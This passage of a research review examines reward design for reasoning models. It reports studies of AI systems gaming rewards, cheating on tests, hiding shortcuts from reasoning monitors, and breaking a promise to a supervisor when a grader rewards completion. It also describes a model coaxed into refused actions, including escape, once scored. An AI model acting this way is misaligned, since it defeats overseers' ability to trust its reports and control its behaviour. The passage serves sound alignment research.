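Suppose the probability is 25% for the first half of the reasoning and 100% from then on. Each token in the first half contributes 0.38 (with natural logarithms) and the rest contribute nothing, so CIR is 0.19. If the model adds enough filler at the start to move the decisive step nine tenths of the way through, CIR rises to 0.34, although the reasoning is no better. CIR therefore measures how late the model settles on the answer as well as whether the text matters.

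The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this rule also gives a score of 1 when GPT-4o mini finds no answer either time. But vague reasoning scored close to 0, so presumably the researchers excluded that case or it rarely occurred.

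They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. The reward depended on the final answer. During training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, both fewer than half. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. These results show that outcome rewards can't be relied on to make reasoning matter more, but not that they generally make it matter less. Dr. GRPO, tried on five tasks, produced much the same reasoning.

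A control experiment supports the low scores. The researchers also trained models to answer directly, without written reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ones that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. So the models didn't need the written reasoning on tasks where the scores were low.

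That isn't always a fault. One task gives a model a short description of a family and asks how two members are related. A model may well be able to answer that at once. Low scores matter when people rely on the text to check the answer. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B came to write only "reasoning process here" before its answers to a number puzzle, copying the placeholder from its instructions.

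### Reasoning that matters but is wrong

CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also both rose on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where accuracy improved slightly less, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this improvement with a problem about the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3-|x|$. After training, the model's reasoning is longer and full of calculations. The model describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and concludes that the area is 4.5. The answer is right, but the region is a square with a diagonal of 3, which happens to have the same area. The model also derives the contradiction $0 = 3$ and continues despite it.

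A reader could reach 4.5 by following this text, and the answer may well have depended on it. Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid, and an outcome reward doesn't either.

### Training for dependence on reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the scores. For eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers, and then applied ordinary GRPO. These are approximate values at the end of training.

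| Examples imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without the examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This suggests that the model had lacked a usable way of reasoning about these tasks, and that GRPO could build on one after the model had learned it from a few examples.

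The other approach adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

The researchers tested the two rewards only separately. Each reward raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The obvious way to game SR is to copy the question into the reasoning, so the researchers also scored the text after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

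Because the terms are added, a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning can earn the same reward as a right answer with vague reasoning. Both earn 1 when $\alpha = 1$, the value that worked best. RightDiff avoids this by multiplying its two rewards.

Some of the resulting text is also poor. In one example, a model trained with the CIR reward was asked for the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It wrote two lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and then answered 557. Cutting off the last line would probably change the answer, so such a response could score well on CIR. The reward makes the model depend on its text, but doesn't ensure that the reasoning in that text is sound.

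### Paying for "unknown"

Hiding part of the input tests whether the answer depends on the evidence itself. In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three versions of each image. The first is the original. The second hides the regions needed to answer the question, and the model should answer "unknown". The third hides only irrelevant regions, so the original answer still holds. Without the third version, the model could learn to say "unknown" whenever part of an image is hidden.

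The rewards for the answer are as follows, where every $\gamma$ and $\rho$ is a positive constant.

| Image | Original answer | Another answer | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or irrelevant regions hidden | $1$ | $0$ | $-\gamma_{\text{unk}}$ |
| Evidence hidden | $-\gamma_{\text{guess}}-\gamma_{\text{corr}}$ | $-\gamma_{\text{guess}}$ | $\rho_{\text{unk}}$ |

When the evidence is hidden, repeating the original answer earns the lowest reward, on the assumption that the model could have reached it only by a shortcut. That assumption holds only if the mask covers all the evidence. A language model and an object detector choose which regions to mask, and they can miss some of the evidence. If they hide the ball but leave the net and the court visible, a model that looks carefully and still recognizes a tennis match gets the lowest reward. Xu's penalty for shuffled video frames had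 the same weakness.

The full reward also includes terms for using the required format and drawing boxes around the relevant regions. To test the result, the researchers had people mark the evidence in 1,500 questions from 15 benchmarks. They hid the marked evidence, or replaced the whole image, and counted how often each model declined to answer. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Evidence hidden | Image replaced |
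|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GRIT | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| DeFacto | 64.1 | 61.4 |

These figures do measure dependence on the evidence. The replaced images are especially useful because they contain no masks for a model to detect. DeFacto still answered more than a third of the questions after their images were replaced.

The comparison with the other two models is less informative, because DeFacto's training rewarded it for saying "unknown". A model without that training may guess when the evidence is missing and still use the evidence when it is there. Xu and colleagues report no abstention rates for their variant without the counterfactual reward, so it isn't clear how much that reward contributed.

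Their other results measure accuracy or the position of the boxes. Compared with GRPO rewarding only correct answers and format, the full method raised accuracy on VSR, a test of spatial relations, from 58.4% to 71.0%, but lowered it on ScienceQA from 85.9% to 83.6%. The score for how well the model's boxes matched the human ones rose from 20.9 to 35.5, as expected, since the full method also rewards the boxes directly. A box, like a sentence of reasoning, is a model output and doesn't necessarily show what determined the answer.

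### Measuring the effect of one region

*Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a reward that needs no "unknown" answer. It measures how much less probable the model's own answer becomes when a region $\Omega$ of the image is neutralized:

$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q).$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $q$ the question and $I$ the image. To neutralize a region, the trainer replaces its internal representation with the average of its surroundings. Any such change might disturb the model a little, so the trainer does the same to three other regions of similar size and compares the effects:

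$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega^{\text{ev}}) - \text{mean}(s^{\text{non}})}{\text{std}(s^{\text{non}}) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\Bigr) + 0.1\,m.$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ scores correctness. In one example, two rollouts correctly answered "4" when asked how many wheels a car had. Plain GRPO would have rewarded them equally. Instead, the rollout that relied on cars normally having four wheels scored 0.11, while the one that counted the unusually arranged wheels in the picture scored 0.78.

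However, the reward is very sensitive to small differences in $m$. Suppose that neutralizing the three other regions lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer then gets a reward of about 1 if neutralizing the evidence lowers the log-probability by 0.6, but about −0.02 if it lowers the log-probability by 0.4. A wrong answer that depends on the evidence can therefore get a higher reward than a right one, although the paper describes correctness as the dominant influence. With only three regions for comparison, chance will often decide whether an answer falls above or below the threshold.

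Several probes tested whether the signal tracks the evidence. In a model without this training, neutralizing the chosen region had more effect than neutralizing the others on 63.4% of counting questions, where chance is 50%. With a blank image, the figure fell to 40.4%. When the chosen region was a random object, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. The signal is therefore real but noisy, partly because the regions are ordinary object boxes that nobody matched to the question. The probes validate the measurement, but they don't compare the model's dependence on the evidence before and after training.

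The main results are accuracies, which are only indirect evidence that a model depends on the picture. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 67.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but by only 1.3 points for the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. In a controlled comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy was 73.8% with the new reward and 61.2% with a reward for correctness alone. However, the correctness-only run also fell from 66.2% to 36.0% on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, so it seems to have had some problem besides learning shortcuts. The rise in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on FREAK, from 12.2% to 26.4%, is better indirect evidence of dependence, because the pictures in FREAK contradict what people would normally expect.

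Dependence on the image isn't always desirable. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank picture, including one that asks whether a cement truck weighs 20 ounces, 20 pounds or 20 tons. The original model chose 20 tons. After training, it replied that it couldn't tell from the image. *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behaviour, but general knowledge is enough to answer the question.

### Blocking what the model attends to

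Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, let the model's own attention determine what to suppress. When a word in the prompt attends to part of the image unusually strongly (more than two standard deviations above the mean), the trainer replaces the information from that part with an average over the image. The training objective then adds a reward for the difference between the normal predictions and the suppressed ones:

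$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{cf}}\bigr).$$

This term is outside GRPO's reward, so normalization can't cancel it. But it applies to right and wrong answers alike, and it encourages dependence on whatever the model already attends to, which may be an irrelevant detail. Reported average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 53.9% to 55.3% with GRPO, and from 55.6% to 58.5% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These gains don't show whether the model came to rely on the right parts of the image.

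### Perturbing the reasoning steps

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces group causal counterfactual policy optimization, which changes the reasoning instead of the image. It aims to fix a problem with outcome-only rewards, which give nothing to a sound method with a small slip but full reward to a lucky guess. The researchers sorted solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by whether the steps were valid and whether the answer was right. Two process reward models still scored lucky guesses about as high as good solutions, and scored sound methods with a small slip almost as low as solutions that were wrong throughout.

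The new method has the model divide its reasoning into marked steps. For each step, the trainer takes the model's internal representation $u$ and the resulting answer distribution $q(\cdot \mid u)$. It then makes small changes to $u$, giving $g_m(u)$, and compares $q(\cdot \mid u)$ with $q(\cdot \mid g_m(u))$. A stability term rewards the step if the two distributions stay close. An expressiveness term lowers the reward if the changes quickly make the representation weak and uninformative. The trainer combines these rewards with the usual final-answer reward and distributes them over the tokens of each step.

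The stability term and CIR score steps in nearly opposite ways. If a model's answer is already fixed and doesn't depend on the text it writes, changing a step leaves the answer the same, so the step looks perfectly stable, but its CIR would be zero. The two can be reconciled, because the answer might survive a slight change to a useful step but not the step's complete removal. The expressiveness term is meant to exclude empty steps, but a representation can be strong and persistent while encoding a shortcut.

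Nobody can say what answer should follow from a slightly altered internal vector, either, whereas the correct result of mirroring a photograph is known. Wang and colleagues also describe GRPO's several attempts at one question as counterfactual experiments, but those attempts all respond to the same input, so a cue that predicts the answer there can help every one of them. The paper reports better results than other methods on a range of benchmarks, but that alone doesn't show that the model relies on its stated steps.

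### Acceptable answers that still taught cheating

Even if every rewarded answer is acceptable, the reasoning accompanying it can teach something else. An experiment with GPT-4o mini used programming exercises whose prompts included test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, which counted as cheating. The researchers generated solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special treatment, and 28% of the solutions were cheats. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats with a language model and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

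Next, the researchers trained the model on these honest solutions but left out the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

The proposed explanation is that training on the reasoning in the honest examples, without the instruction, teaches the model to think about passing tests unprompted, which may lead it to cheat on a new problem. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of these examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to work around the faulty test but then wrote a correct program.

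Models can also pick up traits from another model's output through patterns unrelated to its meaning, mainly when both start from the same base. To check for this, the researchers trained other models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates, but in every model it ended higher than when the instruction was kept. These patterns therefore can't explain the whole effect. The researchers didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

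This experiment used supervised training on a small dataset with an artificial change of prompt, and the researchers don't think it explains cheating by today's leading models. But outcome-only GRPO is similar in that if a model considers a shortcut and then solves the problem properly, the update reinforces both.

### Where should the reward apply?

Penalizing bad reasoning can make shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what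 a model writes in its reasoning.

Rewards can distort the reasoning too. *Evidence-RL* includes a variant that averages the evidence score over the whole reasoning text instead of applying it to the final answer. The model raised the average by leaving out words that depended little on the image. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds" before answering 2. The variant earned higher training rewards than the standard version, but its average gain on the benchmarks was slightly lower, at 10.6 points instead of 11.3.

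These results favour applying a consistency reward to the final answers. A model whose shortcut fails on the altered input loses the reward whether or not it mentions the shortcut, so it gains nothing by hiding it. Rate matching similarly bases the reward on how often a behaviour occurs, not on how the model describes it. Running an answer on a changed task can also catch problems a reader would miss, such as a list of trains written as if it were a rule.

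The experiments by Yu and colleagues are a partial exception, because their rewards for CIR and SR improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Those rewards depend on how the reasoning text affects an answer, and they don't penalize the model for admitting to a shortcut. A model can still game them by delaying the decisive step or by writing invalid steps that lead to the answer. Training the model to imitate a few dozen good examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures even when neither was part of the reward. A developer who does this can keep CIR and SR, along with tests that hide the evidence, as independent checks that the model hasn't been trained to pass.

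## Could a policy that seeks reward pass the consistency checks?

A consistency check catches a shortcut when the cue it relies on gives the wrong answer for the altered copy. But a policy might instead work out which answer the grader (the verifier or reward model that scores it) will accept, and give that answer. If the grader requires correct answers for both a photograph of the boy and the cat and a mirror image of that photograph, the policy's surest way to earn the reward is to look at each picture and answer correctly. During training, this policy could behave exactly like one that is trying to answer the user's question.

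The two policies behave differently when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. For example, Xu's penalty for shuffled video frames would reduce a policy's reward for correctly calling a dog brown in both the ordered and shuffled versions of a clip. A policy that has learned the rule would earn the maximum reward by answering "brown" for the ordered clip and "black" for the shuffled one. A check that assumes a false relation between the two answers therefore favours the policy that seeks reward.

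*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran right because running right had worked, which required no idea of a grader. A model can also cheat out of narrow habit rather than reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may also behave well for as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

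### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

The grader scores answers, so reward-seeking can spread only by accompanying answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this process. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level $T$ is

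$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

Evolutionary biologists know this as the Price equation. The first term, selection, is positive when the update makes responses with the trait more probable. The second term measures changes in the trait score of the same response. It is zero for traits that are visible in the text, such as agreeing with the user. Reward-seeking is harder to measure because the same text can come from different motives.

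Suppose 20% of a model's responses come from reasoning about the grader, and an update makes each of these 1.2 times as probable and every other response 0.95 times as probable. The share of responses with this trait rises from 20% to 24%, so the trait's covariance with $\omega$, the factor by which the update multiplies a response's probability, is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. A consistency check affects this calculation only by changing $\omega$. It lowers $\omega$ for responses that rely on a failing cue, but it does not make responses aimed at the grader rarer if they pass as often as the others.

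Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. They then tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much its answers changed with the suggestion. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong one. A shortcut gains ground within a group of rollouts when it is right more often than the model's own calculations. Suggestions that were right half the time probably met this condition for so small a model, and they were well above the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

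The formula closely tracked the measured change, which shows that the researchers could estimate its terms from samples. But because the formula is an identity and computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, the close fit doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the run.

### Does more variety help?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces the Trait Selection Decomposition framework. It explains changes in how common a trait is by measuring the training pressures behind them, so that researchers can test arguments they have mostly made in words. Apollo Research verified the framework across several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This is a difficulty for consistency training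 because seeking reward is one of those strategies.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, it can dominate by the end of training if there is enough variety. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial probability and variety.

A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose training covers $N$ environments, each with its own shortcut that works nowhere else. In each environment, the local shortcut appears in a share $q$ of responses and reward-seeking in a share $p$. Both always succeed, and almost everything else fails. The logarithm of a strategy's share grows in proportion to how often training reinforces it, so while both are rare,

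$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta p^2, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\eta q^2}{N},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $1/N$ appears because a local shortcut gains only from training in its own environment, whereas reward-seeking gains from all of it. From starting shares $p_0$ and $q_0$, reward-seeking takes over after a time of about $1/(\eta p_0)$ and the local shortcuts after about $N/(\eta q_0)$. Reward-seeking therefore wins if

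$$N > \frac{q_0}{p_0}.$$

Reward-seeking needs more than 1,000 environments to overtake the local shortcuts if they start out 1,000 times as common. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer raises the required number tenfold, which gives the straight line.

This calculation leaves out a third strategy, honestly trying to do what the user asked. That also works across environments, and a language model probably starts out doing it far more often than it reasons about graders. Varied environments favor reward-seeking over narrow shortcuts, but not over honest effort. Reward-seeking gains on honest effort only if it succeeds more often. This can happen when a task is impossible as stated and the grader accepts a fake solution, or when a task is vague and guessing the grader's standards helps. The harm from variety therefore depends on how many environments have such flaws.

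Adding altered copies of one task also differs from adding new environments. A mirrored photograph removes a cue but adds little incentive for the policy to reason about graders. The prediction applies more to a developer who adds many kinds of checks across many kinds of tasks.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A counterfactual test for reward seeking changes what a model believes the grader rewards and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The simplest version puts this information in the prompt. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains a stray block of metadata indicating that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

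Prompts are an unreliable way to change a model's beliefs, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treats the conflict between grader and user as a test and sides with the user. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. These documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't just imitate the behaviour.

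The first experiments used matters of coding style on which a model has little reason to care, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses feature $f$ when the grader $G$ favours it and the other party $D$ opposes it, the grader gap is

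$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other party.

The design needs an opposing party because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law, so it used comprehensions. Without a stated conflict, a model that serves users could follow the grader's style just because it assumes users want the same thing.

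### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to any authority in the documents.

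Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

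| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it trained on any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, and nearly all of the difference came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. This is a bad sign for ordinary safety tests, because a model that keeps its promise 91% of the time appears fixed, but here its honesty depended on a belief about grading that another set of documents could reverse.

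This change was hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. In tests designed to tempt them, the early and late checkpoints both discussed the grader in about 30% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

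### How far can the measurement be trusted?

The researchers checked the method on versions of GPT-OSS 120B that they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, also reports results for models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The grader gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the ordinary GPT-OSS 120B and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly.

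The gap measures only relative influence. The documents always reverse both parties' preferences together, so a model that ignored both parties' preferences would have a gap of zero, and so would a model that gave them equal weight. The researchers matched the length and variety of the two sets of documents, but they can't rule out another difference that makes one party more persuasive. In some environments, the models seldom recalled what they had learned from the documents.

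The rise during o3's training may also be particular to that run. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) describes repeating the experiment as a course project on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and not finding the effect. One small replication isn't conclusive, and Olmo 3's training may have differed from o3's in length or in how much it rewarded attention to the grader. But the result suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking, just as it didn't always teach models to list trains.

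### Training on environments that invite cheating

If flawed environments give reward-seeking its advantage, training on many of them should make reward-seeking much stronger. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find.

The cheating carried over to other graded tasks. Anthropic collected dozens of examples of the model hacking, cheating and gaming benchmarks. On tasks unrelated to benchmarks or grading, however, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. But when the researchers added a prompt saying its performance would be scored, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do what it had refused to do.

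This pattern would be hard for a consistency check to catch. Every copy of an input that a trainer scores is part of a graded task, so a policy could be perfectly consistent across all of them and still behave differently elsewhere. Here the model behaved better without a grader, which is the safer direction, but other models might not. A policy that is honest only because a grader seems to be watching would behave worse without one.

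Astral Codex Ten also relays a possible explanation for the result from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. On this view, quick habits, such as an irritating prose style, spread from training to ordinary use, while plans that a model works out to reach a goal appear only where they serve that goal. Always saying "yes" is a quick habit, which consistency training is well suited to remove. The explanation rests mostly on everyday experience with current models, so it still needs testing.

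### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the results.

| Model or developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
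| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 10% or more |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 10% or more |
| Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | 10% or more |

Three other OpenAI models ranked between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 4.1%, an agent would cheat about four times in every 100 opportunities, and at 0.8%, about once.

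The differences in cheating rates between developers show that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of current training. The low rates are weaker evidence that a model doesn't seek reward. A reward-seeking model that recognizes the benchmark and knows that its grader penalizes cheating has a strong reason not to cheat, so it could score the same as a model that wouldn't cheat anyway. The benchmark alone can't distinguish the two, but contrastive documents could help.

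### Repairing environments and hiding the checks

The most direct remedy is to repair the environments. If tasks are possible and graders accept only what users want, reward-seeking has little advantage over honest effort. Helff and colleagues tested a small repair by training one copy of a model with a verifier that renames the trains, and that copy did not learn to list them. They measured only this shortcut, not whether the model had become less sensitive to what the grader rewards. The Hacker Opus study indirectly supports repairing environments by showing the harm that bad ones can do. Repair also can't remove reward-seeking that already exists, because a policy that predicts what a perfect grader will accept still gets full reward.

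Another remedy is to use checks that the policy can't anticipate. The renaming verifier does this in part, because it applies the new names after the model has committed to an answer. Even a policy that knows about the renaming can't pass with a list of names. Other shortcuts survive the renaming, though, so a trainer would need to draw from a wide range of edits. If the possible edits rule out everything except a real solution, the policy has to find one, whatever its motive. This protects answer quality on tasks with exact checks, but it offers much less protection where no exact check exists or where the policy believes no grader is present.

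### Varying the stated grader

A trainer could also change what the prompt says about the grader and require the answer to stay the same. Suppose the user asks for an odd number, and a note in the prompt says that the grader rewards odd numbers in one version and even numbers in the other. The actual grader rewards odd numbers in both versions.

| Policy | Note says "odd" | Note says "even" | Average reward |
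|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | Odd | Odd | 1 |
| Trusts the note | Odd | Even | 0.5 |
| Works out the real grader | Odd | Odd | 1 |

This training would penalize a policy that trusts the note, which is worth doing because o3 failed this test. But it can't distinguish a policy that follows the user from one that has learned to ignore notes because the real grader rewards ignoring them. Højmark and colleagues give an example of the second pattern, in which a model writes that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

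Their experiments use opposed beliefs to measure reward-seeking and don't train against it. They warn that such training might change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its aims. A developer who trained on the test could also no longer use it as an independent measurement. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several targets that a policy could pursue and still do very well in training. A test that changes beliefs about the grader could miss a policy that pursues one of the others.

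### Making good behaviour pay

Developers can also try to give honest motives the same advantage that reward-seeking has. One method, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompt to instruct the model to do what a flawed grader rewards. A model that follows instructions then earns the reward too, without acting against the user. Researchers have tested this method, and Højmark and colleagues judge that it partly reduces the harm but can lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. The earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini fits this account, since cheating fell when the training prompts kept the instruction to pass the tests.

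The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a broader approach that OpenAI has tested. Researchers supplemented ordinary reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, among other things. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking, so good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread across tasks.

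The count of 44 doesn't measure how large the improvements were, and every benchmark is a graded task. A model that had learned that graders value honesty might improve on the benchmarks just as much as one that had become more honest. Applying Højmark and colleagues' documents to the model before and after this training would help show which had happened.
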